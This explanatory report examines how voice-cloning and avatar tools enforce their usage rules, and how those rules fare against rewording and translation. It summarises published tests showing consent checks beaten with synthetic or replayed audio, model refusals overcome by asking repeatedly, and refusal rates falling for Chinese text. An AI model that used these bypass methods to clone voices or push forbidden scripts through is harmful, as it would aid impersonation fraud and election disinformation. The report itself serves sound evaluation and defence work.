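# How well usage rules for AI voice and avatar generators hold up against rewording and translation

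## How voice and avatar generators enforce their usage rules

AI voice generators turn text into spoken audio (text-to-speech, or TTS). Many also offer voice cloning, which uses a recording of a person to produce new speech in their voice. Avatar generators produce video of a lifelike figure, either an invented presenter or a copy of a real person, speaking a script the customer types. Both are persona tools, meaning they supply a speaker for words someone else wrote. Businesses use them for dubbing, training videos and narration, and people who have lost their speech to illness use them to talk. Fraudsters use them to pose as a victim's relative in distress.

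Companies that sell voice and avatar generators publish usage policies that set out what customers may not make. HeyGen, which sells avatar videos, bans scams, hate speech, election falsehoods, political campaigning and copies of real people made without their consent in its *Content Moderation Policy* (2024). ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, applies its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) to both what customers submit and what the software produces, and counts failed attempts as breaches.

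A company can enforce a usage rule only when it can detect a breach, and users can phrase a forbidden message in many ways and in any language the tool supports. Much of what outsiders know about the companies' checks comes from policies and help pages, which describe what the checks are meant to do but not how well they work. The measurements below come from tests of text filters, which voice and avatar generators can use, rather than from tests of the generators themselves.

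### One script, from sign-up to appeal

A customer might ask a voice generator to read a thirty-second script in a particular man's voice. In the script, the man tells his mother that he has a new phone number and asks her to call him on it that evening. The request is harmless if the customer is that man, but a stranger would be using the message to start a fraud.

According to ElevenLabs' 2024 notice *An update on our preparation for elections*, users of its cloning tools must give contact and payment details to open an account, and the company uses these to reject accounts linked to fraud or high-risk regions. ElevenLabs has not seen any script at this stage, so the check screens only the customer.

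The next check is whether the person whose voice or face the tool copies has consented. Its strength varies a great deal. *Alania-2* (2026), a technical report on a Turkish voice-cloning system, describes a weak and a strong form in the same product. For an instant clone, the user merely states that the speaker consents, and the developers concede that nothing else prevents misuse. For a professional clone, the speaker must read a text aloud live, and the software compares that reading with the uploaded recordings. ElevenLabs has a similar live comparison called Voice CAPTCHA. Its *Strengthening and protecting elections* also describes "No Go Voices", a screen that compares uploaded samples with the voices of politicians, celebrities and other prominent people.

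A live comparison would probably stop the stranger, who cannot read aloud in the son's voice, but the list of prominent voices would not, since the son is not famous. Many products have had weaker safeguards than either of these. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. HeyGen's researchers write in *HeyGen Voice* (2026) that the platform requires verified consent from the person whose voice a customer clones. The company is more cautious in its policy, where it warns that its automated checks vary by feature and do not establish that every voice or use is authorised.

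The script then goes through an input filter, which checks the text before the tool generates anything. Partnership on AI's *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation* describes how Synthesia, another avatar company, also moderates at this stage. A text filter checks the words but can't tell who will hear them. The message to the mother contains no threat, slur or request for money, and it is word for word what the real son would write. Potapov's *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, written for the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against child sexual exploitation online, notes that harmful output may be merely persuasive language that does harm because of how someone uses it off the platform. A company may also supply only one of the tools involved, with the script coming from a text generator and the voice from somewhere else.

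During generation, the model itself may refuse a request, without a separate filter. Developers train language models to refuse harmful instructions. A conventional text-to-speech engine has no such training and reads aloud whatever text it receives, so refusals in a persona tool mostly occur where a language model drafts, edits or translates the script. For the phone message, that model would have no more information than the input filter had.

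An output filter checks the finished speech or video, or a transcript of it. OpenAI's text moderation service gives separate results for input and output, and OpenAI's guide *Moderation* warns that a refusal can set off the filter because it discusses the harmful subject. Checking both input and output helps when the text changes in between, such as when a model expands a short prompt into a long script, but when a voice or avatar generator reads out a script, the transcript is the same text. ElevenLabs says it may also classify speech after generating it, to support human review and investigation.

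Human reviewers can consider more than a filter can. ElevenLabs says it reviews possible violations in context, including the purpose of the content. At HeyGen, a video may stay "pending" until automatic review ends. If the video is rejected, the customer can send HeyGen its number and explain its purpose, and HeyGen then offers a manual review. However, the customer could lie in that explanation, for example by falsely claiming to be someone's son.

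The company learns about the listener only through user reports, after the harm is done. The mother or the son can complain, and ElevenLabs has a form for people who believe that someone has used their voice without consent. It also designs its systems to trace generated audio back to the account that made it. HeyGen asks anyone reporting content for a link or a copy, which someone who took a phone call may well not have. Customers can appeal a block or a ban they think was wrong. HeyGen doesn't promise to reply to appeals, but where possible it assigns a moderator who did not make the original decision.

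### Whose voice, and which words

Identity rules govern whose voice or face the tool may copy, and content rules govern what the voice or avatar may say. Under its identity rules, HeyGen lets a customer clone another adult's voice only with that person's prior, explicit and informed permission, forbids cloning anyone under 18, and requires its own written approval for celebrities, political candidates and dead people. Both kinds of rules apply at once, so a candidate's permission to clone her voice does not make a campaign video permissible on HeyGen.

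Rewording the script does not affect a consent check, because the software compares one recording with another, or with a stored list of protected voices, before anyone submits the script. The exception is a voice that the customer describes in writing instead of supplying as a recording. HeyGen's identity rules also cover designed voices that imitate an identifiable person. To enforce those rules on a written description, a check must recognise the person from the words, so synonyms and translation can affect the result.

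Enforcing content rules depends on wording and language at every stage. Text that breaks a rule still breaks it when reworded, but a filter has to reach the same result on different words. Translation changes the whole vocabulary, and the filter may have had little training material in the new language. This is usual for low-resource languages, which have little text or speech available for training AI systems. A human reviewer who does not read the language would also struggle to judge the text.

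Some persona tools also translate speech. Adobe describes its AI dubbing as translating spoken dialogue while keeping the original speaker's voice characteristics. Synthesia tells customers in *AI Dubbing* that automated systems review dubbed content. A company offering such a tool can check a script before or after translating it, which determines the language its filter must handle. A check before translation may have good English to work with, but it doesn't cover the sentences the audience hears or any change in meaning the translation introduced. A check after translation covers the actual output but needs a filter that works in the target language. Running both costs more but catches most of what a single check would miss, provided the second check works well.

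### Keyword lists, classifiers and guard models

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the main filtering techniques. It discusses them in relation to sexual images of children and nonconsensual intimate images, but the techniques for text prompts are general.

The simplest way to enforce usage rules is a keyword list. The company keeps a database of forbidden terms and blocks any prompt that contains one. Lists work on terms that have no innocent use, but they are too rigid for words with both harmful and harmless senses. NIST notes that users get past them with altered spelling, synonyms, and trial and error. A paraphrase that avoids the listed terms gets through, and so does a translation, unless the company also has a list for that language.

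A trained classifier scores each new text instead of checking it against a list. People label many examples as violating or acceptable, engineers train a model on those labels, and someone chooses the score above which the tool blocks a text. Classifiers can tolerate some rewording because they can weigh several cues together, but they are limited by the examples they were trained on. NIST points out that human labellers may disagree about what counts as a violation, and that classifiers need updates as new patterns of abuse appear. More training also can't solve the problem that consent is usually not evident from an image or a clip of someone's voice.

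Guard models are language models that classify text as allowed or forbidden. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 3 takes either a user's prompt or a model's answer and writes out whether it is safe or unsafe, with the category of any violation. Google's ShieldGemma takes a text and a policy in ordinary language. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), it computes the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the answer to whether the text violates the policy, with a cut-off of 0.5. *CoPE* (2025) nevertheless places ShieldGemma among the systems with fixed categories of harm, which developers have to retrain when the rules change. With newer guard models, such as GPT OSS Safeguard 20b, a company can supply its own written policy and revise it without retraining. That would suit a persona tool, whose rules on endorsement or campaigning may not match any standard category.

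Guard models handle paraphrase better in principle, because a language model represents more of a sentence than its vocabulary. In practice, their performance depends heavily on the subject. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested moderation systems on the output side with 100 harmful items in each category. Detection ranged from 38% to 100% among the systems compared. On privacy violations, OpenAI's omni-moderation caught 46%, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% and Qwen3Guard, on its strict setting, caught 93%. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, the same three caught 88%, 77% and 100%. A filter's overall score is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat an impersonation script.

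### Counting errors

A filter can go wrong in two directions. Suppose it checks 1,000 scripts, 100 of which break the rules (the counts are invented):

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden scripts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Permitted scripts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The miss rate is the share of forbidden scripts that the filter lets through, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted scripts that it blocks, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Lowering the blocking threshold reduces misses but raises false positives.

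F1 combines both kinds of error into one number between 0 and 1. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of blocked scripts that were really forbidden (80 of 125, or 64%), and recall, the share of forbidden scripts that the filter blocked (80%). It can also be calculated from the counts by dividing twice the correct blocks by the sum of twice the correct blocks and all the errors, which here gives 160 / (160 + 45 + 20), or about 0.71.

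F1 depends on the mix of permitted and forbidden scripts in the test set, so two F1 scores are comparable only if their test sets have a similar mix. If the same filter checks 9,900 permitted scripts alongside the 100 forbidden ones, which is closer to ordinary traffic, it blocks 495 permitted scripts and its F1 falls to about 0.24, even though neither error rate has changed. The same arithmetic applies to detectors for AI-generated content, and in discussing them NIST reports a related complaint from experts that a balanced score can hide the most damaging error. Some studies therefore fix the false positive rate at a very low value and report how much the detector still catches.

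### What a second check adds

Companies combine several checks to make up for the weaknesses of each, which is known as layered moderation. ElevenLabs' *Safety* says that the company's safeguards sometimes block legitimate users and miss malicious ones, and that it relies on further layers to catch what the first one misses. A further layer catches less if it fails on the same scripts as the first.

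If one check misses 10% of forbidden scripts, another misses 20%, and their failures are independent, 2% of forbidden scripts pass both (0.10 × 0.20). If instead every script that the better check misses also gets past the other, 10% pass both and the weaker check adds nothing. In a language that both checks handle badly, each might miss 50%. Then 25% pass both if the failures are independent, and 50% if they overlap fully. In the independent case, the two miss rates rise by factors of 5 and 2.5, so the share passing both rises by a factor of 12.5, the product of the two.

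Extra checks also add false positives. Two independent filters that each wrongly block 5% of permitted scripts will together block 9.75% of them.

Accidents happen when every layer of safeguards fails at once, and assuming that the layers fail independently can make this seem much less likely than it is. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which is about methods for making AI systems safe in general, shows that ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent.

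In one test, three text filters all failed to detect the same kind of scam. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examined romance-baiting, a fraud in which the scammer spends weeks or months building affection before money comes up. The researchers had a language model write 250 week-long conversations from the trust-building stages and ran every message through Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective. The filters flagged 2.0%, 18.8% and 1.6% of the conversations, respectively. All of these flags were mistakes triggered by innocent content. For example, OpenAI's filter classed an affectionate remark about awkwardness as harassment. Because none of the filters correctly detected a single conversation, combining them would not have helped.

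Llama Guard 3 did catch some fraud. It flagged 97.6% of invented tax scams, which are short, urgent and threatening. The other two filters, which were designed to detect toxic language, flagged none, so using all three together worked no better than using Llama Guard 3 alone. The conversations were synthetic and the filters are no longer the newest, so the exact figures are a limited guide to performance today. The reason the filters miss friendly scams is less likely to become outdated. They judge one message at a time, and a friendly message contains nothing for them to flag.

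A voice or avatar generator probably benefits from combining a voice comparison with a text filter. They work on different material, so the voice comparison may still catch a reworded script that gets past the text filter. An input filter and an output filter that process the same words in the same language will tend to miss the same scripts. If human reviewers see only what the filter has flagged, they mainly correct false positives and do little to catch what it missed.

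### Policies on paper and in use

In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago examined how companies write usage policies and how customers experience their enforcement. They studied text and image generators but not voice or avatar tools, so their findings apply to voice and avatar tools only by analogy. In late 2024, they collected the policies of 14 US-based tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney.

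The companies disclosed much more about what they forbid than about how they detect it. All 14 banned attempts to get round the system's restrictions, 13 had explicit rules on output and 10 had them on input. Only seven mentioned automated detection and five mentioned human review, though a company may run filters that its policy does not describe. Five told users how to report problematic output other than copyright infringement. Five offered an appeal short of legal action, in most cases against account restrictions rather than blocked prompts. Twelve made users liable for the output. HeyGen and ElevenLabs are more explicit than most of the 14, since both publish procedures for reports and appeals.

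To study customers' experiences, the researchers gathered Reddit posts about moderation in creative work, kept 1,123 relevant ones, and analysed a random 130 with their 3,839 comments. The posts covered six tools, and users of all six described the system blocking plainly malicious requests, such as pornography, scams or hate speech. Complaints about false positives turned up for five of the six, as did complaints about inconsistency. One user could not ask an image generator for a "headshot", presumably because of the word's violent sense. Another found that a request for a wedding between two comic-book heroes failed but succeeded when reworded to name a different pair, although both versions raised the same copyright problem.

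This kind of evidence is better at revealing wrongful blocks than misses, because people complain in public when a filter stops them, while someone who has obtained forbidden material has good reason to keep quiet. Company figures have a similar gap. Gao and colleagues report that ChatGPT declined more than 250,000 requests for images of US political campaigns before the 2024 election, but that number means little without the count of requests that got through.

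The researchers recommend clearer explanations, publication of any list of banned words, and warnings or modified output instead of outright blocks where a filter is likely to be wrong. One ChatGPT user complained of having to redo a message ten times to find the word that triggered the filter. A public list would end that guessing, but for dishonest customers as well as honest ones. It would show the dishonest ones what to reword if the filter matches words, but would help them far less if the filter judges meaning.

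## Cloning politicians' voices: a test of six tools in 2024

Companies can block particular voices as well as particular words. In May 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, tried to make six popular voice-cloning tools produce false statements in the voices of well-known politicians. Four in five attempts succeeded. Only ElevenLabs blocked any of the politicians' voices outright, which it did by recognising them.

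The researchers tested the products themselves, so their results are direct evidence about persona tools, but only as they worked in 2024. They used a fixed set of statements and reported no reworded or translated versions. The test therefore provides much more evidence about identity rules than about content rules.

### Six tools, eight voices, five statements

The researchers ranked publicly available voice-cloning tools by web traffic and took the top six: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Descript, Invideo AI and Veed. They chose eight politicians: Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from the US; Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer from the UK; and Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton from the EU. For each politician, they cut one public video down to a sample of about two minutes.

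The researchers tested each tool with the same five statements in every voice. In four of them, the politician confessed to memory loss caused by strong pills, spending campaign money on personal expenses, a rigged count, or lying for votes. In the fifth, the politician told people not to vote because of bomb threats at polling stations. Eight voices and five statements made 40 tests per tool, or 240 in all. A test counted as a safety failure if the tool produced a convincing clip in a recognisable voice, even if the researchers had to get round a safeguard first. At least two researchers had to agree that the clip could mislead people.

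| Tool | Convincing clip | Blocked | Unconvincing clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Descript | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| All six | 193 (80%) | 25 (10%) | 22 (9%) |

Speechify and PlayHT each failed all 40 of their tests, although their rules were very different. PlayHT had no explicit policy against cloning people without consent, misleading content or election interference, while Speechify banned the first two. Veed banned all three and also barred customers from using its text-to-speech feature for statements about politics, yet it produced 27 convincing clips. Its other 13 clips were poor imitations, so its better score probably reflects weaker voice cloning rather than stronger safeguards.

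Descript, Invideo AI and Veed had a safeguard that required customers to supply a recording of a set statement, which rules out audio lifted from a speech or an interview. The researchers supplied synthetic recordings made with other tools, and the three products produced 99 convincing clips in 120 tests. The other 21 may have been unconvincing because the software was cloning a voice that was already synthetic. Callum Hood, head of research at the organisation that ran the test, told Huo (2024), in *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards*, that vulnerable tools make the others more vulnerable too. A company that relies on a set statement therefore depends partly on how strict its competitors are.

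The researchers encountered only one check on content. Invideo AI at first rejected the bomb-threat statement as frightening and potentially misleading, but only for two of the eight voices, and it accepted the identical request on a second attempt. A filter this inconsistent is unreliable even when customers don't reword their requests.

Invideo AI also writes scripts, and by default it expanded on what the researchers typed. It turned the one-sentence bomb-threat statement into a minute-long video in which Biden's voice urged people to stay away from the polls as a safety measure. Most of that speech was not in the typed text, so an input filter would not have checked it.

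The 240 tests are not fully independent, because a tool that has cloned a voice can usually read all five statements. The results are closer to 48 observations, one for each pairing of tool and politician. Five statements about elections are also a small sample of what a company might want to forbid. All eight politicians are famous, so the test can't show how the tools treat a private person's voice.

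The Center for Countering Digital Hate campaigns for binding rules on AI companies, and its own researchers judged which clips were convincing, presumably knowing whom each clip was supposed to imitate. Their judgement affects only the number of clips rated convincing. It is much easier to establish whether a tool blocked a request, and 215 of the 240 tests (90%) produced a clip of some kind. The researchers submitted no permitted requests, so the false positive rate is unknown. They also scored only the tools' output, so a company that traced the clips and banned the account a day later would have received the same score as one that did nothing.

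### ElevenLabs' list of blocked voices

ElevenLabs had a particular reason to protect politicians' voices. In January 2024, automated phone calls in a fake Biden voice told New Hampshire voters to stay home for the primary. A New Orleans magician had made the audio for a Democratic consultant and showed the Associated Press how he did it with ElevenLabs' software, according to the agency's story in Newsday (2024). ElevenLabs banned the account responsible, Fortune reported in *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024).

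ElevenLabs then introduced its "no-go voices" safeguard. In the announcement, *How ElevenLabs is Preparing for Elections in 2024*, it said the safeguard would detect and prevent voice clones of candidates in presidential and prime ministerial elections, starting with those in the US and the UK.

The test results closely match that description. ElevenLabs blocked all five statements for each of Biden, Harris, Trump, Sunak and Starmer, which accounts for its 25 blocks. It blocked none of the other 15 tests, which used the voices of Macron, von der Leyen and Breton, and produced 14 convincing clips and one poor one.

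ElevenLabs blocked requests based only on which politician's voice was being cloned, because its software compares voices rather than scripts. Paraphrasing the bomb-threat statement or translating it into French would not have unblocked Sunak's voice.

The list's geographic coverage is enough to explain the result for the three European politicians. The list began with US and UK elections, and none of the three was a candidate in either. The result is not evidence that the safeguard works less well in other languages, because the published statements are all in English. Voice matching might be less accurate for recordings in some languages than in others, but the test did not measure that.

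A blocked-voice list protects only the people the company has put on it. ElevenLabs started with candidates for the highest office in two countries, which left out most of the world's politicians. A company can add thousands of names, but it can't list everyone whose voice a scammer might clone to call their relatives. The software can also fail to recognise a listed voice. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported in 2024 that its journalists had obtained clones of Biden and Taylor Swift despite the new safeguard.

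Once a voice passes the identity check, only the content rules can block a clip. ElevenLabs' policy at the time banned false claims that could discourage people from voting, but its software still produced the bomb-threat statement for all three European politicians. A text filter could reasonably have caught that statement, since telling people not to vote because of a bomb threat is suspicious in anyone's voice. The four confessions are harder to catch because, like the phone message to the mother, they deceive people only when the voice belongs to someone who never said them. Blocking statements like these depends almost entirely on the identity check, and a text filter can add little, however well it handles paraphrase.

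Because the identity check doesn't examine the script, it also blocks uses that the rules allow. In January 2024, according to Fortune, ElevenLabs permitted clones of public figures for humour or mockery if listeners could clearly tell the result was parody. Software that rejects Biden's voice before there is a script can't apply that exception. The company later brought its rules closer to what the software could enforce. In its update before the US election that November, ElevenLabs described a ban on mimicking candidates and elected officials and did not mention satire.

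Of the six companies, only ElevenLabs answered the Associated Press's questions about the test. Aleksandra Pedraszewska, its head of AI safety, welcomed the findings, said the company was constantly improving its safeguards, and hoped competitors would introduce similar ones. The company told Huo of the US broadcaster NPR that it blocked public figures' voices at high risk of misuse and had more work to do. The other five companies did not reply to NPR either.

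### A ticked box and a recorded voice

Consumer Reports' March 2025 review covers private people, whom the test of politicians' voices left out. It found that four of six companies took no basic technical step to confirm consent. Its investigators cloned a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required them only to tick a box confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice, or to make a similar declaration, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

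The other two companies, Resemble AI and Descript, had additional requirements. Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but NBC Miami reported that the investigators got past this by playing existing audio from a computer. Descript required the speaker to record a specific consent statement, which is difficult to fake without a voice clone from another service.

ElevenLabs did best in the politicians' test but was among the weaker group in this one. Descript, which had produced 34 convincing clips of politicians, now had one of the better safeguards. The results are compatible because how well a company does depends heavily on whose voice the testers try to copy. A list of prominent people doesn't protect an unknown employee, while a consent statement offers everyone the same protection.

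A ticked box records a customer's promise, which may deter a careless customer and gives the company grounds to close the account of someone who lied, but it provides no information about the speaker. A technical consent check uses the audio itself and can test up to three things. It can require particular words, which excludes most existing recordings of the person. It can require a live reading, which is supposed to exclude audio prepared in advance. It can also compare the reading with the uploaded samples to establish that both come from the same voice. Resemble AI's safeguard failed because the software could not distinguish a person speaking from a loudspeaker, and the set statements in the 2024 test failed because the software accepted synthetic speech. Even a check that tests all three things must still distinguish real speech from a good imitation.

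Language can affect this kind of check, although the wording of the eventual script cannot. The speaker has to read a consent phrase that the company supplies in a particular language. *Create voice consent*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, calls for a language tag along with the recording, for example. If a company offers no phrase in a speaker's language, an honest customer may be unable to complete the check, or the company may have to accept weaker proof.

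Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that Consumer Reports used a small sample, relied on information from the companies themselves, and got no response from some of them. The review's central point still required little judgement, because anyone can see whether a sign-up page asks for a recording or only a ticked box. ElevenLabs charged for cloning, but Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* puts the price at $5 and describes it as not much of a barrier.

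### The tools since the tests

PlayHT, one of the two tools that failed every test in 2024, closed on 31 December 2025 after Meta bought the company that July, according to ElevenLabs' *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*. ElevenLabs is a competitor and wrote the page to attract PlayHT's former customers. The results for Invideo AI and Veed date from 2024, and the most recent ones for Descript from 2025, so they may not describe those products today.

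ElevenLabs has considerably extended its list of blocked voices. By the US election of November 2024, it said the list covered hundreds of candidates, elected officials, other political figures and celebrities. The company had also built a classifier to detect political content and used human reviewers, which began to address what people could make a permitted voice say. Its 2026 description of the list covers public officials in general, and the company says it updates the list as new election campaigns begin.

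These descriptions would now cover Macron and von der Leyen, but they don't include any names from the list or figures for how often the software recognises a listed voice. ElevenLabs' help page *What are No-Go Voices?* still describes an extension to other languages as work in progress. It doesn't specify whether this means adding more public figures from countries where people speak those languages or improving how the software matches recordings in those languages.

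ElevenLabs' consent check still depends on the type of clone. Only a professional clone requires the customer to verify the voice with a fresh recording, and it needs at least 30 minutes of audio, according to Limebear's *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning* on the company's website. An instant clone needs only about a minute of audio. The customer uploads the audio, confirms having the right and the consent to clone the voice, and saves the clone, according to ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning*.

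The stronger check therefore applies to the more accurate product, which suits a company that sells voices for audiobooks and advertising but is less useful against fraud. A minute of speech is much easier to find online than half an hour, and a caller trying to deceive a worried parent doesn't need studio quality. For someone who is not famous, the main barrier to an instant clone at ElevenLabs is still the one Consumer Reports criticised.

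Speechify appears to have added a safeguard since 2025, but it seems ineffective. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America (2026), a US consumer group, asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate the company. UCLA law students who tested the product for the complaint found that Speechify now asked customers to read a script aloud before cloning a voice, but accepted a recording of entirely different words. Customers could also skip the reading by uploading a file. They then ticked the same kind of box as before.

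The students cloned Biden's voice from one of his speeches and had it repeat the message from the New Hampshire calls, two and a half years after those calls. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) also alleges that Speechify offered a ready-made imitation of Barack Obama under the name "Mr. President", for which the group could find no licence. A consent check on uploaded audio wouldn't apply to a voice the company supplies itself. According to the complaint, Speechify never answered Consumer Reports' questions in the earlier review. The complaint presents one side of a dispute, and it gives examples rather than a count of attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

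The students also gave Speechify scripts for several familiar phone scams, including an unpaid delivery fee, a demand from the tax authorities and a grandchild in need of bail. Speechify read them all aloud without a warning. The scams were undisguised, so no rewording was needed to get them through. Existing filters could probably have stopped at least one of them, since Llama Guard 3 flagged almost all the invented tax scams in the study of romance-baiting.

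## Hateful sentences read aloud in English and Chinese

Some other speech software, like Speechify, reads out whatever text it receives. In 2025, researchers asked five speech systems to read hateful sentences in English and Chinese word for word. Two of the systems never refused. The other three, which run on language models, sometimes refused, but much less often in Chinese than in English.

All five systems are engines or models that a company can build into a persona tool. The researchers tested no finished persona tools, so the results are only indirect evidence about them. The test also did not cover consent or whose voice the systems used.

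The English set had 413 comments from YouTube and Reddit. The Chinese set had 881 posts from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and Tieba, a discussion forum. The Chinese posts covered subjects such as gender, race, home region and sexuality. The researchers submitted each sentence ten times because a language model can respond differently to the same request.

Google's text-to-speech service and IndexTTS are conventional engines. The other three systems are audio-language models, which handle both speech and text. GPT-4o-mini-audio is a conversational model from OpenAI, and GPT-4o-mini-tts is a version of it for reading text aloud. Qwen-omni-turbo is from the Chinese company Alibaba.

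| System | English: tries refused | English: sentences refused all ten times | Chinese: tries refused | Chinese: sentences refused all ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google text-to-speech | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IndexTTS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 87.0% | 80.1% | 36.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 42.8% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 9.9% | 9.2% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

### Reading without refusing

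The conventional engines did not refuse any of the sentences in English or Chinese. Toxicity-rating software scored transcripts of their speech at about 0.8 out of 1, so the audio did contain the hateful content.

Google offers its engine as an online service and could have put a filter before or after it, but no check stopped these sentences. A company that builds a voice product on such an engine has to add its own content checks. The safety section of *Alania-2*, the report on the Turkish voice-cloning system, covers consent, the handling of recordings and the labelling of speech as AI-generated, but lists no check on what a customer has the voice say.

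GPT-4o-mini-audio refused about twice as many English attempts as GPT-4o-mini-tts. The researchers suspect that adapting the model for reading aloud weakened its safety training. OpenAI may also have wanted a reading tool to refuse less, since there are good reasons to record unpleasant text, such as a racist character's lines in a novel or a hateful post quoted in a documentary. The researchers submitted no harmless sentences, so the false positive rate is unknown, and the stricter model may also block more legitimate readings.

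### Asking again

The share of tries refused is the chance that a single request fails. But someone who wants a recording can ask again, so the share of sentences a model refuses all ten times is a better guide to how much protection it offers.

In English, GPT-4o-mini-audio refused 80.1% of the 413 sentences every time and a similar share of all tries, so it read out about 82 sentences at least once. In Chinese, it refused more than a third of tries but only 6.3% of the 881 sentences every time, so it read out about 825 at least once.

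These figures also show that refusals were concentrated on particular sentences. If each English try had independently had an 87% chance of refusal, the model would have refused only about 25% of sentences all ten times (0.87^10). It actually refused 80.1% of them all ten times.

Among the sentences it read aloud at least once, GPT-4o-mini-audio refused about a third of tries in both languages. The rate was 35% in English, or (87.0 − 80.1) / (100 − 80.1), and 32% in Chinese, or (36.1 − 6.3) / (100 − 6.3). The languages therefore differed mainly in how many sentences the model refused every time.

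Occasional refusal is weak protection because a user who succeeds once has a recording to post as often as they like. If a model refuses a sentence one time in three, two independent tries will both fail only one time in nine. Even if the model refuses 90% of the time, ten independent tries have a 65% chance of producing at least one recording.

Refusals would be more effective if the provider kept count of them, because an unrecorded refusal only delays the user a little. ElevenLabs, for example, treats failed attempts as breaches of its policy, so a customer who keeps asking could in principle lose their account.

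In English, by contrast, Qwen-omni-turbo refused about 38 sentences every time and almost never refused the others. Repeating a request would have gained a user little, but only because the model had already read nine in ten sentences aloud.

Language models also respond inconsistently in written chat. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports tests in which models received each harmful prompt five times. With the randomness setting at zero, 5% to 12% of prompts got both refusals and answers, depending on the model. At 1.0, 12% to 24% did. Some of these apparent inconsistencies were errors by the software that judged the responses.

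In Chinese, GPT-4o-mini-audio was less consistent than that. Its two Chinese figures imply that it refused at least 33% of the sentences on some tries and read them aloud on others, since a sentence with mixed results can have been refused at most nine times out of ten. A model does have more chances to switch in ten tries than in five, though.

### Hate without slurs

Some of the English comments express hatred without an openly abusive word. To find them, the researchers picked out the sentences in which software that marks toxic words found none. GPT-4o-mini-audio still refused these more than 60% of the time.

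A keyword list containing only the words that the marking software recognises would have blocked none of these sentences. The model must have been responding to something else, most likely the meaning of the sentence. The software may have missed a misspelt or unfamiliar slur in a few cases, but that is unlikely to explain most of the refusals.

Abusive words probably still made refusal more likely, since the refusal rate for all the English comments was 87.0%, but they did not guarantee it. The researchers also wrote 62 English sentences with exactly one harmful word in each. A keyword list containing those words would have blocked every sentence, but the model refused them in 71.1% of tries.

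Taking the slurs out of a hateful script would therefore often not be enough to get it past GPT-4o-mini-audio. It is less clear how much removing them would help. The researchers compared different sentences, not two wordings of the same one, so the 60% figure does not measure the effect of paraphrase. That figure also comes from the strictest of the five systems, and a separate text filter may react more to individual words than this model did.

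### Different languages, different sentences

The researchers attribute the lower Chinese figures for OpenAI's two models to the greater supply of English material for safety training. That is plausible, and a fall from 87.0% to 36.1% is too large to be chance. But the Chinese sentences come from different websites and are not translations of the English ones, so they may contain milder insults or insults that depend on local knowledge. The toxicity scores cannot show which set is worse, because the researchers used a different classifier for each language.

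The 62 sentences that the researchers wrote themselves give an idea of how much the choice of material matters within one language:

| Model | English comments | English sentences written for the test | Chinese posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 87.0% | 71.1% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 42.8% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 9.9% | 0% | 2.4% |

The figures show the share of attempts each model refused. GPT-4o-mini-tts's refusal rate differed more between the two English sets than between the second English set and Chinese. Qwen-omni-turbo refused more often in Chinese than on the second English set. Only GPT-4o-mini-audio refused far less often in Chinese than on either English set, so the evidence for a language gap comes mainly from that model.

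When the researchers supplied the hateful sentences as recordings instead of text, the share of Chinese sentences that GPT-4o-mini-audio refused all ten times rose from 6.3% to 44.0%. Across all tries with recordings, it refused 58.7% in Chinese and 97.9% in English, a smaller gap than with text.

The method of counting refusals may also have exaggerated the gap. The researchers noted the phrases that usually began each model's refusals, then counted every response that opened with one of them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this kind of count with the verdicts of two AI judges and finds that it can be too high or too low. Counting opening phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% according to the judges, because the model often began with a refusal and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, which tends to refuse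 in a conversational way, the phrase count gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%.

The toxicity scores suggest that something similar happened in Chinese. The conventional engines read everything out and scored about 0.8. GPT-4o-mini-tts had no counted refusals, so it should have scored about the same, but it scored only 0.54. Qwen-omni-turbo scored 0.37, although only 2.4% of its tries were counted as refusals. Both models also scored lower than expected on the English comments, but by less. They probably read out fewer hateful sentences in Chinese than their refusal rates imply. They may have refused in words that the count missed, softened the text or garbled it.

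Even a real gap between English and Chinese would be weak evidence about low-resource languages. Chinese has an enormous amount of text and speech for training, and several of the leading AI developers are Chinese. Refusals might well be rarer in a language with much less training material, but this test doesn't show how much rarer.

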